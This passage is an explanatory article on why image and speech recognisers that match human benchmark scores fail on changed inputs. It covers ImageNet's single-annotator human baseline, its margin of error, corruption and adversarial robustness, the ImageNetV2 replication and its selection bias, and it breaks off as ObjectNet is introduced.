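# Why image and speech recognisers with human-level benchmark scores fail on slightly changed inputs

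## What it means to say a machine recognises as well as a person

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "kettle" or "whippet". Speech recognition means turning recorded speech into written words. The leading systems for both are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through examples. Since 2015 developers have reported several times that such a system equals or beats people on a standard test. Over the same years researchers have found that many of these systems fail on inputs that give people little trouble, such as a blurred photograph, a familiar object in an odd place or a speaker with a strong accent.

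Human-level benchmark scores are mostly compatible with failures on slightly changed inputs, because a benchmark score measures something narrower than "as well as a person" suggests. How much narrower depends on where the benchmark's inputs came from.

### How a classifier gets its score

A classifier assigns an input to one of a set of categories. Developers build an image classifier from pictures that people have already labelled. A neural network takes in each picture as a grid of numbers and computes a score for every category. The training program compares those scores with the label, then slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers so that the right category would have scored a little higher. It repeats this process over the whole collection many times.

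A large enough network could do well on its training pictures by doing little more than memorising them. Developers therefore hold back some labelled pictures and score the finished classifier on those. A benchmark is a fixed collection of inputs with accepted answers that anyone can use to score and compare systems. A survey of such tests, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), likens this way of testing to a closed-book exam.

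The best-known benchmark for pictures is the 1,000-category part of ImageNet used in an annual competition from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers made it. They searched several image search engines for each category's name, along with variants ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid online workers voted on whether each picture showed the thing named, and the organisers kept those that a convincing majority approved. About 1.2 million pictures went into the training set. The organisers gathered another 150,000 in the same way and divided them at random into 50,000 for developers' own checks and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels they kept on their server.

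This is same-source testing: the test inputs come out of the same procedure as the training inputs. (Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed".) What the score then estimates has an exact form. Write *D* for the endless supply of labelled pictures that the procedure could yield. The quantity of interest is the probability that the classifier *f* gives the wrong category for a picture *x* with label *y* from that supply, and the error on *N* test pictures stands in for it:

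$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)\neq y]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]$$

The right-hand side is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) calculates that with 10,000 test pictures, the random selection of pictures moves the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. A bigger test shrinks that margin, but the estimate still doesn't apply to pictures from outside *D*, such as those from a car's camera in sleet. The classifier may do as well on those as before or far worse, and we can't tell which from the benchmark score.

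Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* uses the example of a kettle on a stove. Suppose that nearly every kettle in the training set stands on a stove, and so do the kettles in the test set. A rule that responds to stoves would then pass the test, as would a rule that responds to kettles. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule like the stove one a shortcut. They argue that if all the tests use data from the same source as the training data, nobody can distinguish between rules that agree on that data, however much they differ on other data.

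### Two claims of parity

A parity claim is a statement that a machine's score equals or exceeds the human baseline, the score people got on the same benchmark. Two such claims, one about images and one about speech, have shaped much of the later debate.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error rate of 4.94% on the ImageNet test pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues had measured a human error rate of 5.1%, based on one trained annotator. As far as the 2015 team, from Microsoft Research, knew, theirs was the first published result to surpass people on this test.

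In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system transcribed telephone conversations with about as many errors as professional transcribers made, 5.9 per hundred words. Its chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, said, "We've reached human parity." The recordings came from Switchboard, a collection in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, 2016). Within months, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), by a team at IBM, disputed the human error rate.

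ImageNet's top-5 error is the share of pictures for which the right category is not among the system's five best guesses. A system that ranks the right category fifth, after four wrong ones, gets full credit. The organisers allowed five guesses because each picture has only one label but may show several things. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a classifier cannot determine which fruit the label refers to. An error of 4.94% means that none of the five guesses matched the label for about 4,940 of the 100,000 test pictures.

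Russakovsky and colleagues also tried a stricter count that accepted only the top answer, and another that weighted mistakes by how distant the confused categories were. All three counts ranked the competing systems in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only the top-5 count. That is a good reason to use it to compare machines with each other, but a stricter count might still change how machines compare with people.

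### What the claim can mean

"The machine recognises as well as a person" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest claim is that the machine and the people scored equally on this sample. To support it, a tester has to give both sides the same pictures (or fair samples of them) under the same answering rules, choose people whose preparation is known and suits the comparison, and use enough pictures that luck cannot explain the difference. These details matter because the machine's error rate of 4.94% and the human rate of 5.1% are only 0.16 percentage points apart. The result also depends on what counts as "the machine". Kaiming He and colleagues reached 4.94% by combining the outputs of six networks; their best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on the pictures set aside for developers' checks.

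A much stronger claim is that the machine is as good as people at the task in the world, so that it would recognise kettles wherever people do. To test this, researchers must give both the machine and people the kinds of input that users will supply, including kinds the benchmark leaves out. A kettle in thick fog is hard for anyone to recognise, so a fall in the machine's score reveals a gap only if the human score falls less. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, warn that testers can't assume people are near-perfect on difficult pictures, as they can on clean ones. Testers must also decide what the task is. The ImageNet competition categories include 120 breeds of dog, and few people can tell them all apart or want to learn how.

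Both Microsoft teams knew that a benchmark score is not the same as a general ability. He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that are trivial for people. Microsoft was less careful in its speech announcement, which opened by describing a technology that recognises the words in a conversation "as well as a person does". Further down, Microsoft wrote that the researchers still had to work on background noise at a party or on a motorway, telling several speakers apart, and voices of every age and accent. These conditions are ordinary in conversation, so the opening claim goes well beyond what the Switchboard score shows. Such loose wording is still in use. A September 2026 chapter of *Introduction to Computer Vision* compares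 the ImageNet winners with a human error of about 5%, names a later network as the first to beat that figure, and repeats the label "super-human".

The remaining claim is that the machine uses similar features of the picture to those people use, and in a similar way. Accuracy figures cannot establish this, because two observers who each get 5% of the pictures wrong may get entirely different pictures wrong. The evidence has to come from experiments that put cues in conflict, such as a picture with the outline of a kettle and the surface of another object, and from comparisons of human and machine mistakes picture by picture.

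For many purposes, a machine need not reach its answers the way a person does. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that users in medicine may want something better than the human way of deciding. But the means matter when people infer equal ability from an equal score, because that inference usually rests on an unstated assumption that the means are similar. When a person names 95 kettles out of 100 in a test, the examiner reasonably expects that person to recognise a kettle in a bathroom too, because the examiner has long experience of how people recognise things. The examiner has no such experience with machines, so making the same prediction about a machine requires either evidence that it relies on similar cues or a direct test with kettles in bathrooms.

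### How inputs can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the kind of inputs a system was trained on and the kind it is given. Inputs unlike the training data are called "out-of-distribution". Researchers produce such inputs in several ways, and people often quote a result from one kind of test as if it came from another. The photograph of the kettle on its stove can illustrate each kind of test.

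Newly collected inputs are different pictures of kettles, not altered copies of the original ones. The change can be slight or large. To keep it slight, a collector repeats the original procedure as exactly as possible, with the same sources and the same instructions to the people who check the labels, as Recht and colleagues set out to do. A collector who wants a larger change photographs scenes that the benchmark lacks, such as a kettle upside down on a bathroom floor.

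A corruption is a general degradation, such as noise or blur, that a tester adds to the original photograph without designing it to fool a particular system. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give everyday causes for many corruptions: poor light produces speckled noise, a fast-moving camera blurs the picture, ice crystals cover the lens, and heavy file compression leaves visible traces. Small shifts and rotations, such as those from a jogged camera, also count as corruptions, provided the tester does not choose them for the errors they cause.

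An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a system err. To make a particular classifier mislabel the kettle photograph, an attacker calculates how to make each pixel slightly lighter or darker so that a wrong category, such as "teapot", gets the highest score. A person looking at the altered photograph sees the same kettle on the same stove. The attacker might need a different pattern of changes for another classifier.

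The size of the change is not what separates the last two. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in terms of averages and worst cases. For corruptions, the tester draws a degradation *c* from a set *C* of common ones and asks how often the classifier is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(c(x))=y]\Big]$$

For adversarial perturbations, the tester sets a limit *b* on the size of the change *δ* and counts a picture as correct only if no change within the limit leads to a wrong answer:

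$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le b\big]$$

A classifier can do well by the first formula and very badly by the second, because one harmful pattern among millions of harmless ones barely changes the average but is enough to fail a worst-case test. Which result matters more depends on the use. Common corruptions are the more relevant problem in many practical applications, according to *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). The worst case matters more when someone could gain from an error, for example by getting a forbidden picture past a filter, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) links adversarial robustness to security. The survey also cites a German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2:2020, that contrasts the two kinds of robustness, so a buyer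 can reasonably ask a supplier which kind a figure refers to.

### The order of the checks

The human baseline comes first, because a fault there spoils every comparison that follows. Tests on changed inputs come next, starting with the changes nobody intends as an attack. Questions about means follow, since they help to explain the failures already found and to predict others. Someone judging a parity claim can proceed as follows:

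1. Find out how the testers obtained the human score.
2. Test the system on newly collected pictures.
3. Add noise and blur, and shift or rotate the pictures.
4. Search for small changes that cause errors.
5. Find out which cues the system uses, and why its training favoured them.
6. Compare its mistakes with people's, picture by picture.
7. For a speech recogniser, apply the same tests to recordings.
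8. Word the claim to fit the results.

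## How the human score was measured

The human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet is the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 test pictures in 2014. He worked in the Stanford laboratory that ran the competition. That year's winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.7%. It was a convolutional network ("ConvNet"), the type of neural network that all the leading entrants used by then. Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that he thought the 6.7% figure would make sense only next to a human score on the same test.

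People make errors on the test even though people supplied the labels, because the test is harder than labelling. The labellers only had to confirm or reject a suggested name, such as "Border terrier". In the test, the annotator has to pick the name out of 1,000, and someone who could confirm that a dog is a Border terrier might never think of the name unprompted.

### One annotator and 1,500 pictures

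Karpathy built a web page that showed a test picture beside a list of all 1,000 categories. Each category name had 13 example pictures from the training set next to it. The list grouped similar categories together, such as all the motor vehicles, and the user could scroll through it or search by text. The user then clicked on five categories, the same number of guesses the machines had.

Andrej Karpathy first considered hiring online workers to label the images, then paying students. Next, he organised a labelling session for the experts in his own laboratory, but even people who had worked with these categories for some time found the task extremely hard. He used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, but people still overlooked the right one, and their error rates ran as high as 13–15%. He concluded that the most efficient way to come close to GoogLeNet's accuracy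 was to go through the training himself.

The annotator practised on 500 pictures from the set developers use for their own checks, then labelled a random sample of 1,500 test pictures. At about one a minute, the test pictures took about 25 hours. He recognised some quickly, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of bird or monkey could take several minutes. He missed 76 of the 1,500 (5.1%), and GoogLeNet missed 102 of the same pictures (6.8%).

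Russakovsky and colleagues, who published the experiment, also report on a second expert from the laboratory, who practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. In nearly half of those errors, the expert had not noticed that the right category was on the list.

The 5.1% error rate therefore overstates how well people in general do the task. Several knowledgeable people had tried it and done much worse, and Karpathy kept looking for a better setup until a person could compete with the machine. But his mistakes show that people could do better than 5.1%.

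### The margin of error

Five months later, He and colleagues set their network's 4.94% against Karpathy's 5.1%. The difference of 0.16 percentage points amounts to two or three pictures in 1,500, and a different random sample could easily have contained two or three more pictures that Karpathy found hard. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the size of this effect. With an observed error rate *p* on *n* pictures, it is

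$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \;=\; 0.051 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.051\times 0.949}{1500}} \;\approx\; 0.051 \pm 0.011$$

Karpathy's margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the data are compatible with any underlying error rate from 4.0% to 6.2%. The network's score of 4.94% is well inside that range, so these figures can't establish whether it or Karpathy was better. Karpathy would have had to label about 73,000 pictures, roughly 1,200 hours of work at his pace, to reduce his margin to 0.16 points, the gap between the two scores. The network's margin was about 0.13 points because it classified all 100,000 test pictures.

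Karpathy's win over GoogLeNet is better supported. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.022 that a lead as large as his would arise by chance if the two were equally good. Their calculation treats the two scores as coming from separate samples, but Karpathy and GoogLeNet saw the same pictures, so we can set aside those that both got right or both got wrong. Of the remaining 118 pictures, Karpathy got 72 right and GoogLeNet got 46. If the two were equally good, a split that lopsided in Karpathy's favour would happen in only about one in a hundred such tests. Nobody published such a comparison for the 4.94% result, where the network's score is for the whole test set and the human score is for a small part of it.

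Machines' error rates soon fell below the interval's lower end of 4.0%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* lists a top-5 error of 3.57% for ResNet, which won the 2015 competition, and 2.25% for SENet, which won in 2017. Luck in the choice of pictures is therefore not a plausible explanation for their lead over Karpathy. The parity claim of February 2015 was early, but by the end of that year a machine had clearly outscored this one annotator.

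The interval accounts for chance in which pictures were drawn but not in who labelled them, which mattered more here. The second annotator's 12.0% on 258 pictures has a margin of about four points, so the bottom of that range (8%) is above the top of Karpathy's (6.2%). A third annotator might have scored almost anywhere between the two, or outside them. A buyer who sees a narrow margin around a human baseline should ask how many people were tested.

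### Where the person and the machine went wrong

Karpathy and his co-authors sorted the mistakes on the 1,500 pictures by likely cause. The table gives the main causes and their counts, some of which are estimates.

| Likely cause | Karpathy (76 mistakes) | GoogLeNet (102 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects, with little sign of which one the label meant | 12 | 24 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
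| Photo filter that distorts contrast or colour | 0 | 13 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other abstract depiction | 0 | 6 |
| Closely related categories, such as breeds of dog | 28 | 7 |
| Right category overlooked on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few examples to show how a category varies | 4 | – |

About five pictures also had wrong labels, which cost each side roughly the same.

Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. GoogLeNet failed on small or thin objects such as quills, sunglasses and an ant on a flower stem. Karpathy never missed an object because it was small or thin. A person can infer from a few feathers near someone's hand that the hand is holding a quill. Most of Karpathy's mistakes came from breeds and species he couldn't tell apart or from categories he had forgotten were options. He might also reject "Kelpie" for a brown dog because all 13 examples on the page were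 black.

The figure for filters is the number of misclassified pictures that had a filter, and GoogLeNet might have misclassified some of them without one. Russakovsky and colleagues suspected that the network was not robust to such distortions, but a tester would have to show it the same picture with and without the distortion to establish that.

He and colleagues' network was also uneven. It made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. The team noted that it could identify a komondor (a breed of dog) or a coucal (a bird), which most people could not, but that it failed where the answer depends on context, as with some of the spotlights. Such failures help to explain their caveat about machine vision in general, and the breakdown of Karpathy's and GoogLeNet's mistakes supports it. A benchmark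 with fewer dog breeds and more sunglasses would have favoured the person, even with no change in either side's visual ability.

### Whose score, and under which rules

In February 2015, after several machines had passed his score, Karpathy described human accuracy as a curve, with errors falling as effort and expertise rise. His own error rate was 5.1%, while colleagues with almost no training and less patience had rates of up to 15%. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, and gave about 2% as an optimistic limit. The same network, with its error rate of 4.94%, is thus far better than a novice, level with one well-practised annotator and possibly worse than a group of experts.

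Some data supports the guess about committees. The two annotators had 204 pictures in common. There were only five that they both missed, and two of those had wrong labels. Counting a picture as correct when either annotator got it right gives an error of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. This way of counting favours the committee, because its members would have to know which of them to believe. SENet later reached an error of 2.25%, which is lower than even Karpathy's guess for the committee.

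Specialist knowledge would probably help too, since 28 of Karpathy's 76 mistakes involved closely related categories. For a later study, *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet*, researchers consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience about difficult cases. The best of their trained labellers did about as well as the best model of 2020.

By convention, researchers regard a problem as solved when the best system, without human help, beats a human baseline. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to this convention and call for more tests of people and machines working together. Only 30 of the 1,500 pictures were missed by both Karpathy and GoogLeNet, so a team that always knew which of the two to trust would have had an error rate of 2.0%. Real teams may fall well short of that. Karpathy's colleagues who used the list shortened by GoogLeNet still had error rates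 of up to 13–15%.

The human score also depends on how people are allowed to answer. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of two people who look at Michelangelo's *David* and answer "man" and "marble". They disagree if each may give only one answer, but their lists would probably overlap if each could give five. A person who can answer freely may also say "some sort of terrier", which is sensible but gets no credit on ImageNet. Making people choose from a fixed list prevents such answers and simplifies scoring, but it penalises people who don't know the list well. If the list is short and the things on it are very different, people need little practice but are more likely to guess correctly by chance.

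### How long people may look

Karpathy could study a picture for as long as he liked, but in many laboratory comparisons people see each picture for a fraction of a second. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how much viewing time matters. They took 2,500 pictures from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took of objects in their own homes. The pictures covered 50 kinds of household object, chosen to be unlike one another, and the researchers cropped each picture around its object.

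Each online participant looked at a cross for half a second and then saw a picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A meaningless pattern immediately replaced the picture to interrupt further processing of it. The short durations left no time to move the eyes to a second spot. The participant then had unlimited time to choose one of 50 names, so random guessing would be correct 2% of the time, and had to guess if unsure. Forty-two people saw each picture, seven at each duration, and nobody saw the same picture twice. After removing faulty pictures, the researchers had 200,382 answers about 4,771 pictures.

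A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most participants recognise it. If three of the seven participants recognise a kettle at 50 milliseconds and five do at 100, its minimum viewing time is 100 milliseconds. Pictures that people recognise after a brief flash count as easy, and those that take seconds count as hard. The hard ones tend to have awkward lighting, show an unusual example of the object or have something in front of it.

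Viewing time had a large effect on the human score, most of all for hard pictures. By definition, most people get a picture in the ten-second group wrong if they see it for a quarter of a second or less, and right if they see it for ten seconds. The equipment also affected the score. Mayo and colleagues repeated the test in a laboratory with 12 people, 200 of the pictures and a fast screen. At 17 milliseconds these people were only half as accurate as the online participants, probably because many home screens are slow and leave a picture visible for about twice the intended time. At ten seconds the laboratory group was nearly 100% accurate, so a human baseline taken from the online participants, who were probably more distracted, would have been about ten points too low.

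The experiment also shows why an average over a whole benchmark can overstate a machine's ability. Nearly 90% of measured performance on these benchmarks comes from pictures that are easy for people. On the hard pictures, the accuracy of most models fell steeply, while people in the laboratory who had ten seconds to look did almost as well as on the easy ones. Larger models were usually more accurate than smaller ones on the easy pictures, but barely so on the hard ones. The exception was CLIP, a family of networks trained on pictures together with text, whose larger versions did better on both.

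This comparison has its own bias, because a picture gets into the ten-second group only if most online participants recognised it at ten seconds. The human score for that group therefore can't fall below half, while the machine's score can. The laboratory result is better evidence of a gap, since it came from different people, whose scores were nearly perfect. Cropping removed clutter from the pictures, and the 50 categories included no lookalike breeds, so the findings apply to recognising single, distinct objects.

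Some pictures that were hard for people were also hard for machines. Mayo and colleagues examined a network that learned the hard pictures later in training and misclassified them after smaller alterations. But using three such measures together to sort pictures into short, medium and long viewing times was only 47.7% accurate, so most of what makes a picture hard for people remains unexplained.

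The right viewing time for a human baseline depends on the claim. Someone who wants to replace a worker who inspects each photograph for a minute should compare the machine with a person who has a minute. A researcher testing whether a network resembles the earliest stages of human vision has reason to use brief flashes, because many networks, like those early stages, process a picture in a single pass. A supplier who reports a human score from 100-millisecond flashes simply as "human accuracy" is using a much lower standard than most buyers would assume. Mayo and colleagues estimate that measuring a dataset's difficulty with their method costs a few hundred dollars, so expense is not a good reason to omit it.

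### Giving both sides the same limits

Firestone's paper is about what to conclude when a machine and a person score differently. He borrows a distinction from linguistics and the study of child development between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. The two can differ because of limits that have little to do with knowledge. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall and drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

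He asks researchers to treat machines with the same caution and to look for such limits before they call a difference deep. They can do this in three ways:

- They can put a human limit on the machine, for example by passing its pictures through a model of the eye, which blurs fine detail.
- They can put a machine's limit on people, for example by making them choose from the machine's list of labels. When testers did this with patterns that look meaningless to people, people matched the machine's strange answers more often than chance would predict.
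- They can give each side a version of the task that suits it, much as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money.

An experiment with image patches shows how an unequal test can make a machine look worse than it is. Ullman and colleagues (2016) cut photographs down to small patches. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapsed when the patch was made slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. Ullman's team concluded that people recognise objects by discrete features and that networks work in a fundamentally different way. But the patches came from experiments on people, so they contained exactly what people need to recognise the object. Funke and colleagues (2020), whose work Firestone describes, repeated the search using a network instead of people to find the patches. On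 those patches, the network's accuracy dropped as abruptly as people's had.

So people and machines both show the sharp drop. The network needed different patches than people did, though, which suggests that it relies on different parts of the picture. Firestone considers this difference less important, but it may well matter more to someone who has to predict where a machine will fail, because a machine that relies on other parts of a picture will fail when those parts are missing.

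In Karpathy's test, unequal conditions had the opposite effect and made the machine look better. He overlooked the right category about 18 times, which a network can't do because it scores all 1,000 categories for every picture. Without those mistakes, his error rate would have been about 3.9%, lower than the network's 4.94%. The network had also learned the categories from about 1.2 million labelled pictures, while Karpathy had 500 practice pictures and 13 examples per category.

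Whether to make that correction depends on what the score is for. If it measures how well someone sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories, overlooking a category is a failing and should count. If it is meant to show that the machine *sees* as well as a person, the 18 mistakes are mostly irrelevant, because Karpathy could see the object but had forgotten that its name was on the list. He also had advantages, including years of looking at the world and unlimited time per picture, so correcting only for his handicaps would bias the comparison in his favour.

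Firestone's argument is mainly for researchers who want to know whether machines and minds work alike, and he separates that question from the engineering problem of building a useful system. A buyer should therefore be careful with it. If a recogniser would do well on photographs cropped around the object, that is a reason to think better of its competence, but users who won't crop their photographs need to know its score on uncropped ones. A fair test for a buyer removes only the limits that won't apply in use.

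Some differences between people and networks remain when both are tested under equal conditions. Firestone gives the example of a 2018 study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings of abstract shapes. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched, or whether one was inside the other, but were at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same. The usual explanations don't apply, because people and networks chose between the same two answers, fine detail played no part, and even ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks. Funke and colleagues found a network design that could solve such problems, though by inefficient brute force. On one of the problems, people need six examples to learn the rule, but the best network in Kim's study was still no better than chance after a million.

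## Testing on newly collected images

The mildest test of whether a benchmark score carries over to other pictures is to build the benchmark again by the same procedure. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet in 2019, creating ImageNetV2. All the classifiers they tried scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

The team modelled its new collection on the 50,000 ImageNet pictures meant for developers' own checks, because most researchers had scored their classifiers on them. It took candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources. It followed the original searches and kept to photographs uploaded in about the same years, since cars and mobile phones look different a decade later. Online workers then saw grids of 48 pictures under a category name and clicked on those that matched it. At least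 ten workers judged each picture.

The share of workers who click on a picture is its selection frequency. A low value usually means that the picture is confusing or the label is wrong. To make the new set about as clear as the old one, the team also measured the frequencies of original pictures mixed into the grids, then chose new pictures to match. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would come from that range. The team also removed any chosen pictures it found with wrong labels. The finished set has 10,000 pictures, ten for each category.

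The falls were in top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which a classifier's first guess matches the label. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best classifier's top-5 error rose from about 4% to 10%, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress in the ImageNet competition. The 10% error is about twice Karpathy's 5.1%, though he never labelled the new pictures.

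The falls were too large to be luck. A more worrying possibility was over-use of the old test set. For almost ten years developers had tried out designs on the same pictures and kept whatever scored best, so they might have fitted their classifiers to quirks of those pictures. Recht and colleagues reasoned that later classifiers had been through more rounds of this, so their gains on the old set should shrink on the new one. But the top-1 accuracies of all the classifiers, in per cent, lay close to this line:

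$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\times\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures corresponded to 1.11 extra points on the new ones, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. The team therefore rejected over-use of the old pictures as the main cause. They acknowledged that over-use might have inflated every classifier's old score by the same amount, which this comparison could not reveal.

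The researchers suspected the choice of pictures instead, and built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on a set limited to pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points above it on a set of the ten most-selected pictures in each category. All three new sets had correct labels, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest, as much as between the best and worst networks designed after AlexNet.

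### A bias in choosing the pictures

If selection frequency matters this much, the comparison depends on matching it properly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching failed because ten workers give only a rough measurement of an image's selection frequency.

They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile holds rigged coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but in the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time. The Flickr pool was like the pile of fair coins. It held many unclear pictures, and a few of them were clicked by a higher share of workers than they would have been in a larger group. ImageNet's own pictures had already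 passed a filter, so a high share of clicks for one of them was less likely to be due to chance.

A simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Let *s* be a picture's true selection frequency, *n* the number of workers per picture, and *α* and *β* two numbers that describe how frequencies are spread in the Flickr pool. Under the model's assumptions, the new set is a mixture:

$$p_{\text{new}}(s)=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

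In the team's illustration, with ten workers and *α* = *β* = 2, 4/14 (29%) of the new set has the same frequencies as the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share drops to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed pictures from both sets to workers, with 40 workers seeing each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the first experiment the new set had scored slightly higher. When the team estimated how classifiers would have scored on new pictures as clear as the old ones, the fall shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points, so the exact figure depends on the statistical method, but all three methods reduce the gap by half or more.

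The correction also weakens the case against over-use as an explanation. On this team's classifiers, the slope of the line falls from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. The true slope could therefore be slightly below 1, which would mean a mild form of the shrinking gains that Recht and colleagues looked for. There is still no sign that over-use caused most of the fall in accuracy.

This explains why accuracy fell, but the errors still count as failures, because the new pictures are ordinary, correctly labelled photographs that users would want a recogniser to identify. Researchers still had to check whether people also find the new pictures harder.

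### People on the new pictures

*Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet*, by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020), tested this. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so the researchers first had to identify other correct labels. Three of them spent three months reviewing the predictions of 72 classifiers on about 40,000 pictures from the two sets, marking each prediction as right or wrong. A photograph of a desk could then also count as "monitor" or "coffee mug". Of the original ImageNet pictures, 18.2% had more than one correct label. Multi-label accuracy is the share of pictures for which a classifier's single prediction matches any correct label.

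Five of the paper's authors then trained for the test. They practised on 3,000 other ImageNet pictures, with exercises on easily confused groups such as terriers and monkeys, and wrote a guide to 431 of the categories. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per category. Each person labelled the same 2,000 pictures, 1,000 from each set in shuffled order, and typically spent 26 seconds on a picture. Afterwards the group also reviewed the human answers, mixed with machine answers so that nobody could tell which were their own.

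The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent. ResNet-50 is a standard network trained on ImageNet, and AdvProp is a stronger one. FixRes, the best of the models, was trained on a billion Instagram pictures before ImageNet. Some falls differ by 0.1 from the gap between the scores shown because of rounding.

| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
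| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

Every model in the study lost about 5 to 8 points, while no person lost as much as one point. With 1,000 pictures from each set, the margin of error on FixRes's drop is about 2.3 points, so chance cannot explain it. Person E's drop of 0.7 points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it may be due to chance.

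FixRes outscored two of the five people on the original pictures but scored below all five on the new ones, although its gap with Person A was small enough that it could be due to chance. FixRes could fairly be said to match Person B on the original pictures, but B led by more than four points on the new ones.

In the argument about selection frequency, Engstrom and colleagues showed that online workers, who glance at a grid of 48 pictures, were less sure of the new pictures. Trained people with time and reference material, however, lost almost no accuracy on them. So the new pictures were harder, but the added difficulty lowered the machines' accuracy much more than that of careful people.

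The difference was even larger for the 590 categories of inanimate objects. In these categories, FixRes scored 95.0% on the old pictures and 89.1% on the new ones, while the five people scored between 96.7% and 99.8% on both sets. All five people got ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 classifiers got 27 pictures wrong, 19 of which were labelled as objects, including a cup and a nail.

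Three of the five people had seen the test pictures during the earlier review. Those three stayed away from the data for six months before training, and the other two, D and E, had never seen the pictures and did just as well. A more serious limitation is that all five were researchers who had studied the categories for weeks. Shankar and colleagues left open whether people without that training would lose more accuracy on the new pictures, though there is no obvious reason why they would.

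### Familiar objects in unusual positions

ImageNetV2 changes as little as possible from the original ImageNet test set. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) set out to vary what photographers usually keep the same. People who post a picture of a chair tend to show it upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. A recogniser can learn a shortcut from each of these habits, and a test set from the same website won't expose it.

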